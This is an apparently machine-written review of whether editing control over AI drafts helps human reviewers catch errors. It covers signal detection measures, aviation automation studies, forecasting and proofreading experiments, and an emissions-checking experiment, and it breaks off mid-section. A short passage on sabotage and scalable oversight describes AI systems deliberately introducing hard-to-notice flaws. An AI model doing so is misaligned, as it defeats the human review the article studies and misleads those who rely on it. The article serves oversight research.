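# Does finer editing control over AI drafts help people catch errors, or only keep them engaged?

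## What the question asks and how error detection is measured

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. Doctors check AI-drafted messages to patients, programmers check AI-written code, and translators check machine translations. In accept/reject review, the person can only approve or refuse the output. With editing control, the person can also change parts of it, for instance by correcting a number or reordering the steps of a plan. People who can change more may also notice more errors, or they may only become busier, more satisfied and more attached to the result.

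Suppose an AI system updates a town's annual report on water use. It replaces twenty of last year's figures with new ones, but one is wrong. The report gives household consumption as 4.8 million cubic metres, while the source table has 4.3. An employee checks the report before it goes out. Depending on the tool, she may approve or reject the report as a whole, decide on each of the twenty changes from a list, or rewrite anything in an editor.

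### Four things that interfaces change together

These ways of checking differ in the unit of review (the piece on which she makes one decision), the information on her screen, and the effort each answer takes, as well as in the power they give her.

| | Approve the whole | Decide on each change | Rewrite freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of review | The report | One changed figure | Any passage she picks |
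| Actions allowed | Approve or refuse | Accept or reject, twenty times | Any edit |
| Information shown | Finished text | Old and new figures side by side | Finished text, perhaps with the source |
| Effort of agreeing | One click | Twenty clicks | None |
| Effort of objecting | One click, which also discards nineteen correct figures | One click | Finding and typing the right value |

Suppose an experiment compares approving a whole report with deciding on each change in a list, and people given the list find the wrong figure more often. Editing control may have played no part. The list shows 4.8 beside last year's figure, which makes an odd jump easy to see, and it would do so even if reviewers could only approve everything at once. It also makes reviewers stop at every figure. And reviewers with a slight doubt can easily act on it, whereas rejecting the entire report over a slight doubt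 seems excessive. To credit editing control, the experimenter has to vary only the actions allowed, or vary each feature independently so that every combination occurs.

Information alone can change how well people detect errors. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which people confirmed or rejected facts that an AI had extracted from documents. One experiment varied what participants learned before they began, and the other varied how the screen presented information during the task. Both changes had a significant effect on error detection.

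Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, isolated the effect of effort instead. They had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type the right value. The researchers also varied whether people were offered a bonus for accuracy and how good the first three AI suggestions were, and they randomly assigned people to the eight resulting groups. Any effect of the typing therefore cannot come from the bonus or from early impressions. Few studies separate possible causes this clearly. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found that AI help can lower the share of AI errors that people correct. They tested two kinds of help but could test each with only one AI model, a different one in each case, and they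 acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the help from that of the model.

### Engagement, catches and false alarms

Engagement covers the signs that a person is involved in the work, such as edits made, time spent, and reported feelings of control, ownership or satisfaction. These are easy to collect with software logs and questionnaires, which is one reason so many studies report them, but they are a poor measure of error detection. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the correlation between time on the task and accuracy was below 0.04. In a regression that controlled for other factors, longer times were associated with higher accuracy, but also with more objections to correct figures. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, counts human oversight as effective when the person's involvement has a tangible,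 positive effect on outcomes.

Two proportions describe the results of checking. The catch rate, H, is the share of wrong items that the reviewer identifies as wrong. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct items that the reviewer marks or changes as wrong. Neither is very useful alone, since a reviewer who marks every item as wrong has a perfect catch rate but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

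Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people perceive faint signals, combines the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as a framework for studying how people oversee AI. The theory treats each figure as raising a certain amount of doubt in the reviewer's mind. Wrong figures raise more doubt on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap: some errors look innocent and some correct figures look odd. The reviewer objects whenever the doubt exceeds a certain level, the response threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average doubt that wrong figures raise and the average doubt that correct ones raise. The standard formulas, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out, are:

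d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell wrong items from right ones, and higher values mean better discrimination. The value of c is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to object and negative when the reviewer objects readily.

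Suppose reviewer A catches 60% of the wrong figures and objects to 10% of the correct ones. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, A's d′ is about 1.53 and c is about 0.51. Reviewer B catches 75% of the wrong figures and objects to 20% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.52 and a c of about 0.08. B catches more errors because B objects on less evidence, and is no better than A at telling wrong figures from correct ones.

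In a set of 200 figures with 20 errors, A would object 30 times and be right 12 times. B would object 51 times and be right 15 times. B would catch three more errors but raise 18 more false alarms, so B's way of checking is preferable only if missing one error is worse than raising six false alarms. Which of them makes the higher percentage of correct decisions depends on how common errors are. A leads by 87% to 79.5% in this set, but B would lead by 77.5% to 75% if half the figures were wrong. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the hit rate, the percentage correct and even the hit rate minus the false alarm rate all mix sensitivity with the threshold.

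A lower threshold may still be what an organisation wants. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who design tests of how well people work with AI, give the formula for the best one:

β* = [P(correct) / P(wrong)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

The V terms are the values of leaving a correct item alone (CR) and of catching a wrong one (H), and the C terms are the costs of a false alarm (FA) and of a miss (M). A reviewer should object when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong item as from a correct one. This threshold therefore rises when errors are rare and falls when misses do more harm. Which remedy will work depends on whether the reviewer's threshold or sensitivity has changed. Factory inspectors, for example, often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual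 cause is a changed threshold, and this finding has led to remedies that would not work if their sensitivity had declined instead.

d′ is independent of the threshold only if doubt follows a normal curve with the same spread for wrong and correct items, an assumption that yes/no answers alone cannot test. It also requires many decisions. With a single wrong figure, a reviewer's catch rate can only be 0 or 1, and z is infinite at both. One correction adds one half to the number of catches and one to the number of wrong items, so that four catches out of four count as 0.90, and does the same for false alarms and correct items. A more common correction adjusts only rates of exactly 0 or 1, but Stanislaw and Todorov note that it may be less satisfactory.

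The measurement also depends on the unit of review. Suppose that Reviewer A can only approve or refuse the whole water report, judges each figure independently, and refuses the report if any figure looks wrong. With a 10% false alarm rate on each of twenty figures, A would refuse a flawless report 88% of the time and a report with one error 95% of the time. A's d′ for whole reports is about 0.44, even though A's ability to judge each figure has not changed. To compare interfaces fairly, researchers have to ask every group which figure was wrong.

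Labels differ between studies too. Beck and colleagues report undercorrection, which is one minus the catch rate, and overcorrection, which is the false alarm rate. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a "hit" means accepting correct AI advice and a "false alarm" means accepting incorrect advice. Reversing the labels this way doesn't change d′, but it flips the sign of c.

### Planted errors

Computing a catch rate requires knowing where the errors are, so experimenters often plant them. Beck and colleagues wrote the supposed AI suggestions by hand, copying mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table: a value from the wrong year, a value from the wrong category of emissions, a misspelt number, or a value that broke the reporting rules. Participants caught 82% of the misspelt numbers and 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules. A catch rate therefore depends as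 much on the errors chosen as on the people or the interface, and comparisons across studies with different errors are weak.

Peh and colleagues had a real AI write the draft, then used code to insert errors. They had first instructed the model to state a falsehood about the material, but it refused in all five runs, and sometimes its explanation revealed the intended error. They also included true but surprising statements alongside the errors, because a test that counts only caught errors rewards people for being suspicious of everything.

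Their planted errors include omissions, where the draft leaves out something it should contain. Editing control matters for these errors because a reviewer who decides on each change in a list has nothing to reject when the AI leaves a sentence out, while a reviewer who can rewrite freely can at least add it.

Planting errors makes a study less realistic. Beck and colleagues scored each participant on seven figures, four of which were wrong. At that rate the first factor in the formula for β* is 0.75, while in a workplace where one figure in a hundred is wrong it is 99. People who expect errors to be rare have good reason to object less often, so catch rates are probably higher in the laboratory than in the workplace.

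### Automation bias and the cost of checking

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. If the AI had put a warning beside one figure in the water report and none beside the 4.8, an employee who checked only the marked figure would have made an error of omission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the outcome. The bias can appear as a high threshold or as low sensitivity. A reviewer with a high threshold may see that 4.8 looks odd but let it pass because the machine is usually right. A reviewer who never opens the source table has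 low sensitivity because she has little evidence to judge by, and being able to rewrite the sentence does not help her catch the error.

Whether she looks depends partly on how much effort looking takes. In *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, Wilkins (2026) quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, who observes that people who write something usually know when it is done, while people who check it have to search without knowing whether there is a mistake, where it might be, or what kind to look for. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people rely on an AI more when checking its output takes more effort. Some checks also take more effort than others. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) notes that a reader can do some checks on a scientific paper by skimming it and others only by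 working through the argument. In the water report, comparing 4.8 with the source table takes seconds if the table is on the screen, but deciding whether the table counts the right households may take an afternoon.

The effort of checking a draft is separate from the effort of objecting to it. Showing the source makes checking easier, while requiring a typed correction makes objecting harder. A tool that lets people rewrite freely may also make objecting harder if they can object only by supplying the right value.

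### Sabotage and scalable oversight

The wrong figure in the water report is an accident. Sabotage here means a harmful flaw that an AI system introduces deliberately and makes hard to notice. Catch rates for accidental errors may therefore overstate how often people would find sabotage. The *Sabotage Risk Report* from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the word more broadly to include inadvertent tampering by a model.

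Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI whose work they could not fully check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites an early definition, from 2016, which describes it as the problem of using limited human oversight effectively to align the training of AI models. Many of these methods use other AI systems to criticise or debate the work, but Shi and colleagues write that oversight today still "bottoms out in human judgement". A person who cannot tell good work from bad will let errors through, whatever help they have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action once AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, take on longer and more complex work. It recommends human decisions at defined points, with more scrutiny for actions that are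 risky or hard to reverse.

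## Experiments on human control of machines before language models

Pilots had to approve machines' actions long before AI agents existed. On a modern airliner, the crew enters targets such as a heading or an altitude into the autopilot and a flight management computer, which plans the route. The crew then checks that the aircraft does what they intended. Designers can give this automation more or less freedom. Under management by consent, it cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees. Under management by exception, it can start an action by itself, and the pilot steps in if something looks wrong. Management by consent is therefore a form of accept/reject review in which the unit of review is one proposed action.

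In a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management by consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical. Preferring consent doesn't show that pilots use it well, however, and 78.2% of the respondents said that automation had surprised them at some point.

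### What pilots missed when the automation asked for consent

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict for the pilot to find, which served as a planted error. The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation take actions they should have stopped.

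Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguished two kinds of conflict. A goal conflict lies in the instruction itself, which may break another rule that applies to the flight or be impossible to follow, as when a controller tells a pilot to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. An implementation conflict arises when the automation carries out an instruction differently than the pilot expected, for example by doing too little or too much. In the 2001 experiment, pilots were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, and they missed them most often when the automation did more than they expected.

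How pilots monitor their instruments helps explain this result. According to Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, pilots in highly automated cockpits have moved from scanning the instruments generally to looking at the particular indications that would confirm what they expect. For example, when a crew selects a different runway, some flight management computers delete the altitude restrictions stored for the descent. Pilots do not expect the deletion, so they often fail to check for it.

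People who check AI drafts could make the same mistake. The employee who asked for twenty new figures in the water report will probably check those figures. If the AI has also reworded the definition of a household, she may never look at that sentence.

People sometimes miss an error even when they look in the right place. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the computer page with the information they needed still missed the error. The page was cluttered with numbers that looked alike.

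Trust also affected detection. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that high trust in air traffic control contributed to missed conflicts, but so did low trust in the automation. Automation bias alone can't explain the second result, because pilots who distrusted the automation should then have caught more conflicts. Perhaps distrust does little to help pilots who can't predict what the system will do, because they still don't know where to look.

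In these experiments, people who held a veto still let errors through. The experiments do not show that editing control would have worked better, because all the pilots worked under management by consent. A 1999 simulator study that Olson describes comes closer to a comparison. It introduced a system that loaded clearances into the aircraft's computers automatically, so pilots didn't have to enter them. Pilots who used it were less likely to notice an impossible clearance to descend to a higher altitude. When the aircraft then climbed, they reacted late or in the wrong way, for instance by looking for a fault in the autopilot. They also knew less about the aircraft's current state, including its altitude. Entering an instruction is different from correcting a draft, but the result suggests that people keep better track of information they have to handle themselves.

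### Why active control might help

Experiments with air traffic controllers more directly compared active control with passive monitoring. Under proposals known as free flight, pilots would choose their own routes, and controllers would mostly monitor the traffic instead of directing it. In one simulation, 18 controllers worked in both moderate and high traffic, and the researchers measured how accurately and quickly they detected potential conflicts between aircraft. Passive monitoring and dense traffic each made detection worse. The researchers recommended that controllers keep the authority to separate aircraft.

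The usual explanation is that active control maintains situation awareness, meaning a person's knowledge of what a system is doing and what it will do next. Before telling an aircraft to climb, an air traffic controller has to know where it is and what is above it. She then knows what should happen next, so it is easy to notice if something else happens. A controller who only watches can lose track of an aircraft without any immediate consequence. Researchers call the result the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have handed a task to a machine are slow or clumsy when they have to take it back.

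Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates the decisions of a specialist. After the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much control people had while working with the system was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from active to passive processing of information, though complacency, fading skills and poorer feedback could also contribute. They mainly measured how quickly people recovered from a failure, so the experiment is less direct evidence about whether people would notice a hidden error.

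The result gave designers a reason to look for arrangements between full manual control and full automation. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, explored a range of intermediate levels at which a person and a computer share control of a changing task. These levels are meant to keep the person involved while keeping the machine's help. In an earlier test of this approach on a simulated control task, performance and safety improved both in normal operation and when the automation failed. Editing control over an AI draft is also an intermediate level, since the AI does most of the writing and the person does some.

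People may not notice that they have become less aware of what is happening. In another simulation, controllers practised on a fictional sector of airspace and then worked through four 30-minute scenarios. Their situation awareness was lower when they only monitored traffic than when they actively controlled it, and it fell further as the task load rose. The controllers felt less busy when monitoring but perceived no difference in their awareness, so their own reports would not have revealed the drop.

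There are two reasons to be careful about applying these results to editing. First, active controllers have more information as well as more power, because they know what they have told each aircraft to do. Only part of their advantage might remain if passive controllers could see on a screen what each pilot intended to do. Second, active control takes effort. Olson reports that automation may improve the detection of failures during landing approaches if it reduces the pilot's workload while leaving feedback intact. Some research suggests that pilots who no longer have to manage the details gain a better view of the route and its hazards. By the same reasoning, an employee who spends her time polishing sentences in the water report may have less attention left for the figures.

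### Forecasts that people could adjust

Experiments on forecasting tested whether control makes people more willing to use a machine's output. People often stop using a forecasting algorithm once they learn that it makes mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tried to reduce this reluctance by letting people modify the algorithm's forecasts.

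In their first study, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the scores of 20 real high school students on a mathematics test. The scores were percentiles, which rank each student on a scale of 100. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could earn a bonus of up to $5, depending on their accuracy. The researchers told them, truthfully, that a statistical model had used the same nine facts and that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

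Three groups had to choose in advance between using the model's forecasts and using only their own. The groups differed in how much they could change the model's forecasts if they chose them. A second study repeated the task with 816 people online and varied the size of the permitted changes.

| Study | Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
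|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 32% | None |
| First | Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73% | 5.3 percentiles |
| First | Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 4.7 percentiles |
| Second | None | 47% | None |
| Second | Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |
| Second | Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| Second | Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |

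People were much more willing to use the forecast when they could adjust it, but how far they could adjust it made almost no difference. An adjustment of two percentiles is trivial for a forecast that is typically wrong by 17.5, yet a limit of two attracted people about as well as a limit of ten. People did not use all the freedom they had, even when the limit was two.

In both studies, people who could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate than people who could not. This was because more of them used the model, which was better than their own judgement, not because they had become better at spotting its mistakes.

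The third study separated the effect of adjusting forecasts from the effect of choosing the model. Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned 818 people to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust them freely. After ten forecasts, both groups that could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process than the group that could not. People who could adjust freely were no more satisfied than those limited to 10 percentiles.

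Their accuracy followed a different pattern. Participants who adjusted the model's forecasts freely made larger errors than those who had to accept them, while those who could adjust them only within a limit did about as well as the model. Participants then learned how they had done and chose a method for a second round. Those who chose limited adjustment were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model alone, 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who relied only on themselves. People with different abilities may have chosen different methods, but groups offered limited adjustment as an option also did better than groups offered free adjustment instead.

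Letting participants change the forecasts increased the errors, which suggests that they could not tell which forecasts were wrong. They still liked having this freedom, so satisfaction with editing control is poor evidence that people are using it to correct mistakes.

Control also changed how people regarded the model. Of those who had been able to adjust its forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to use it without any adjustment in the second, compared with 12% of those who had not. The first group also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. If the same happened with AI drafts, people who had spent time editing them might become more willing to approve the next one without reading it. Another possible explanation for the difference is that people who had adjusted forecasts had just seen how large their own errors were, whereas the other group had made no forecasts.

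People are also more likely to use another person's forecasts when they can adjust them. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants the forecasts of another person instead of an algorithm's. The option to adjust the forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share of participants who used them from 21% to 41% for the person's forecasts and from 46% to 69% for the algorithm's. The researchers had also replicated the basic result with a different forecasting task.

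The accuracy results are harder to apply to document review. Participants could edit the model's forecasts but had no information that the model lacked, so they had nothing to check the forecasts against. Much of a student's score may also be unpredictable from nine facts. The employee with the water report, by contrast, can open the source table and see that 4.8 should be 4.3. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments sometimes improve forecasts when people know something important that the algorithm does not.

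### Proofreading one's own text

Someone who rewrites an AI draft becomes partly its author, and many writers believe they are bad at finding mistakes in their own work. A 1993 experiment tested this belief. Participants spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life. After a 20-minute break, they looked for errors, such as "student like" for "student life", in one of three texts: their own essay, an unfamiliar essay by another participant, or another participant's essay after studying an error-free version of it.

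Participants found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by other people. A likely reason is that readers use what they already know to predict the next word. Someone who remembers writing "student life" can read the phrase correctly without taking in the letters. Someone new to the essay has to rely more on what is printed.

Familiarity sometimes helped, though. Participants who had studied a correct version of someone else's essay found more errors than those who saw it for the first time. They knew what the text should say, but perhaps not so well that they stopped reading closely. The researchers repeated the experiment with two weeks between writing and proofreading. They concluded that writers' disadvantage in proofreading their own essays probably came from extreme familiarity rather than from having written the text themselves.

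Later evidence is mixed. In one set of experiments, people felt more familiar with text they had generated than with text they had only studied, even if they had studied its meaning. The researchers argued that this familiarity could lead proofreaders to see what they expect. But Burgoyne and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading*, found no disadvantage in proofreading one's own writing in the first of two eye-tracking experiments. In the second, participants studied their texts to become overly familiar with them, and a disadvantage appeared, but it was weak and not statistically significant. If authorship does hide errors, the effect is probably small or depends on conditions researchers have not yet identified.

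The type of error had a clearer influence. Participants missed wrong words more often than misspellings, and they missed errors in function words, such as "of" and "the", more often than errors in content words. Misspellings were also easier to catch in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. Most errors in an AI draft are likely to be of the kind that is harder to catch, because language models rarely misspell words but can produce a fluent sentence with the wrong figure in it.

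Errors in AI drafts also arise differently from the errors in these essays. The students had usually written the right word and the error appeared afterwards, so they remembered the text correctly. The employee who rewrites a paragraph around the figure 4.8 has no memory of 4.3 that could make her misread it. If familiarity harms her checking, it must do so in another way, for example by making 4.8 feel settled after she has read it five times. The proofreading experiments make this plausible but did not test it. In those experiments, studying a correct version first helped, and this result may be more useful to her because it suggests reading the source table before the draft.

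### Two predictions for AI drafts

These experiments lead to opposite predictions about editing control. The first is that involvement keeps the reviewer's attention on the content. She has to work out what a figure should be before changing it and understand a passage before rewriting it, so her sensitivity should rise. The air traffic experiments best support this prediction.

The second prediction is that control makes reviewers more confident and familiarity with the draft makes errors harder to notice. A reviewer who can change anything may feel that the draft is now hers, which may raise her response threshold for flagging errors in the remaining text. Repeated reading may also lower her sensitivity to errors. The forecasting experiments support the prediction about confidence, but they measured use and accuracy and did not ask people to identify errors. The evidence for the prediction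 about familiarity comes from the proofreading studies and is weaker.

Whether reviewers catch errors depends largely on where their expectations come from. The pilots missed conflicts because they had no clear expectation of what the automation would do. Writers may miss errors because they expect the text so strongly that they read what they expect instead of the words on the page. Editing a draft could lead a reviewer to catch an error or to miss it. If the employee looks up household consumption before she rewrites the sentence, she will expect 4.3 and notice the 4.8 in the draft. If she only improves the wording, she takes her expectation from the draft, including its error. A software log would record one edit in either case.

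Both predictions can also hold at once, in different parts of a document. Suppose a set of reports contains 200 errors, and reviewers who can only accept or reject each statement catch 60% of them, or 120. With editing control, they rewrite the passages that contain 50 of the errors and catch 80% of those, or 40. But they become more confident in the passages they leave alone and catch only half of the other 150 errors, or 75. The total falls from 120 to 115, even though reviewers make many edits and might be more satisfied. An experimenter who examined only the rewritten passages would see a large improvement.

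If reviewers chose where to edit, even a higher catch rate in rewritten passages would be hard to interpret, because noticing an error may have prompted the rewriting. An experimenter can avoid this problem by planting errors throughout the text and randomly assigning the passages each reviewer has to rewrite.

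## Flagging an AI error versus having to correct it

Editing control can discourage reviewers from objecting if they have to supply the right value instead of just marking the wrong one. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this extra work in their experiment with corporate emissions figures.

### How the experiment worked

On each screen, participants saw a table from a company report and a value that an AI had supposedly taken from it, such as Scope 3 emissions of 533 tonnes in 2020. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 its other indirect emissions. Half of the participants only had to mark wrong values, while the other half also had to enter the right ones. Both groups saw the same table and rules, so they had the same information but differed in how much work it took to object to a value.

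The study also varied whether the AI's first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, and offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95, for finishing among the most accurate 10%. This 2×2×2 design let the researchers use all 2,784 people to estimate the effect of each factor.

Every participant checked the same ten tables. The first three were there only to give participants an impression of the AI, so the researchers scored only the other seven, which appeared in random order. Four of these were wrong and three were right. The correct answers came from the dataset behind *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting* (2025), which covers 139 company reports.

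Beck and colleagues predicted that people would object less often if objecting meant more work. Survey researchers know a similar problem, in which some respondents learn to answer "no" because a "yes" leads to follow-up questions.

### Fewer catches but also fewer false alarms

As predicted, people who had to supply corrections objected less often, missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms. They were slightly more accurate, at 68% compared with 66% (p = 0.028, so a difference this large would be unlikely if the requirement had no effect). But accuracy did not change in a regression that controlled for demographics, attitudes to AI and time on the task.

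Beck's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), gives the coefficients from an earlier version of this regression. Averaged over the other two experimental conditions, they imply that the requirement raised the odds of missing an error by about 24% and lowered the odds of a false alarm by about 28%. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) The odds of a correct decision rose by only about 3%.

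The numbers below are invented but roughly in line with these results. They show what might happen if each group checked 700 values, with the same mix of right and wrong values as in the experiment.

| | Only flag errors | Flag and correct them |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values caught, out of 400 | 276 | 256 |
| Correct values marked as wrong, out of 300 | 108 | 87 |
| Correct decisions, out of 700 | 468 | 469 |

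In the invented example, the second group catches 20 fewer errors but also raises 21 fewer false alarms, which is what a higher response threshold would produce. If people had become worse at telling wrong values from correct ones, they would have caught fewer errors without such a drop in false alarms. Sensitivity (d′) barely changes, from 0.85 to 0.91, while the threshold (c) rises from −0.07 to 0.10.

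A higher threshold can still do harm. If one value in a hundred is wrong, then at the same rates the second group would miss five more errors per 10,000 values and raise 693 fewer false alarms. That might be a good tradeoff for a routine database, but not if each missed error could injure someone.

Reluctance to do extra work may be only part of the explanation. To enter a correct value, a person has to look for it in the table, and may find that the AI was right. Some false alarms would then disappear because people had checked more carefully. Beck reports that people spent more time when they had to supply corrections, although some of that time presumably went on typing. If the extra time improved their checking, controlling for time in the regression could have hidden part of the gain in accuracy.

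The abstracts give a more negative impression. In the abstract of the 2025 preprint, Beck and colleagues write that requiring corrections "reduced human engagement" and made people more likely to accept incorrect suggestions. In the abstract of the version published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, they no longer mention engagement but still report that people made fewer corrections and accepted more incorrect suggestions. Neither abstract mentions that false alarms fell or that accuracy didn't decline. The claim of reduced engagement is also doubtful if engagement includes time, since the people who made fewer objections spent longer on the task.

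The experiment tested requiring people to correct errors, not giving them the option. A typical editor lets people change a value but may also let them leave a comment such as "check this". Beck and colleagues did not include a group with that choice. They also scored only whether people judged each suggestion correctly, not whether the replacement values were right. This matters because a false alarm does more damage when the reviewer can edit. She may replace a correct value with a wrong one, whereas a mistaken flag only gives someone a value to check.

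### Which errors people caught

The type of error made far more difference than the correction requirement. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of errors in which the AI had taken a real value from the wrong cell of the table, for the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of errors in applying the rules on what counts as a company's emissions.

These errors need different checks. People can catch a misspelt number by searching for it in the table, because it won't be there. If the value comes from the wrong cell, they also have to read the row and column headings. A figure that breaks the rules may still match the headings, for example when it leaves out some of the company's sites.

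People who do not understand the rules can also reject correct values. One suggestion, for BlackBerry, was correct, but recognising this required knowing the difference between two ways of calculating Scope 2 emissions. Only 21% of participants judged it correctly. With editing control, the others could have replaced it with a wrong figure.

### Attitudes, pay and time

About 3,200 people answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation, and 1,230 of them completed the task a week later. Those with more negative attitudes caught more errors and were more accurate, though they also raised more false alarms. In Beck's regression, people whose attitudes were at least as favourable as the median had about 38% higher odds of missing an error than the rest, but only 11% lower odds of a false alarm. This suggests that they were somewhat worse at telling correct values from incorrect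 ones, as well as less ready to flag errors. Because attitudes were not randomly assigned, sceptics may have differed in other ways that helped them.

Beck and colleagues' coefficients do not clearly support their claim that attitudes were the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. The accuracy gap between the quickest quarter of participants and the rest was more than twice as large as the gap associated with attitudes, and one gap between ethnic groups was even larger.

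Time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated overall, partly because spending longer helped only up to a point. The quickest quarter were less accurate, but the other three quarters were about equally accurate. People spent almost the same time on wrong suggestions as on correct ones, 54 and 55 seconds on average, so a manager could not tell from the time log alone where the errors were.

The bonus did not improve accuracy. It may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best. Beck found that the correction requirement reduced objections further among people offered the bonus, which is hard to explain if the bonus made them try harder. The accuracy of the first three suggestions had no clear effect on later performance.

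### Separating judging from correcting

Beck and colleagues suggest that organisations have one group judge the AI's suggestions and another correct those the first group flags, so that the work of correcting errors does not discourage objections. The employee checking the water report would only need to mark 4.8 as doubtful, and a colleague would look up the right figure.

The researchers did not test this arrangement, but their results suggest that it would produce false alarms. In the invented example above, people who only flag errors pass 384 of the 700 values to the second group, and 108 of these are correct. The second group therefore has to be willing to leave a flagged value unchanged. Its members may introduce errors if they assume that every flag is justified, but by checking each value afresh they can remove many of the false alarms and keep the additional errors caught.

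A single reviewer could also do both jobs, first marking everything doubtful and then making the corrections. This might reduce the problem without removing it, because she would still know that each mark meant more work later.

The results may not apply to professional work for other reasons too. The participants were online crowdworkers who checked only ten tables, and supplying corrections might become more of a burden over a longer task. An accountant would probably know the rules better and might feel more responsible for the result. The experiment also had no group that extracted the figures without AI suggestions, so it can't show whether people missed errors because of the suggestions or because the tables were hard to read.

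### Making people think before they accept

Some experiments have made people put in more effort before they accept an AI's answer by using cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that interrupt quick judgement and make a person think about the case. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis.

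Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 people online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In the three forcing designs, people had to decide for themselves before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. Other participants either worked without AI or saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with the AI's confidence level.

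| Correctly identified the ingredient to replace | Without AI | Suggestion shown at once | With a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps helped people resist wrong suggestions, but people without AI still did much better on the same meals. This shows that an AI's suggestion can stop people from finding an answer they would have found alone. The emissions experiment has no such comparison with people working without AI.

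Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. Based on the averages, people with a forcing step were right on about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. This small loss on the many correct suggestions offset a larger gain on the few wrong ones. Forcing seems most useful where following a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

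People also rated the forcing designs as more complex. Across the designs, they tended to handle the AI's errors best when they liked and trusted the system less. A company that chooses its review tool by user satisfaction could therefore catch fewer errors.

The benefit also varied with people's need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Among low scorers, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only when it is likely to improve the decision. That requires predicting where the AI or the person will go wrong.

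### Having to give reasons

A written reason is another way to make people stop before accepting changes. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this in *Think Before You Accept* with university students revising their own work. Commercial writing assistants often list several changes and offer to make them all, so accepting everything takes one click, while choosing among the changes takes much more effort.

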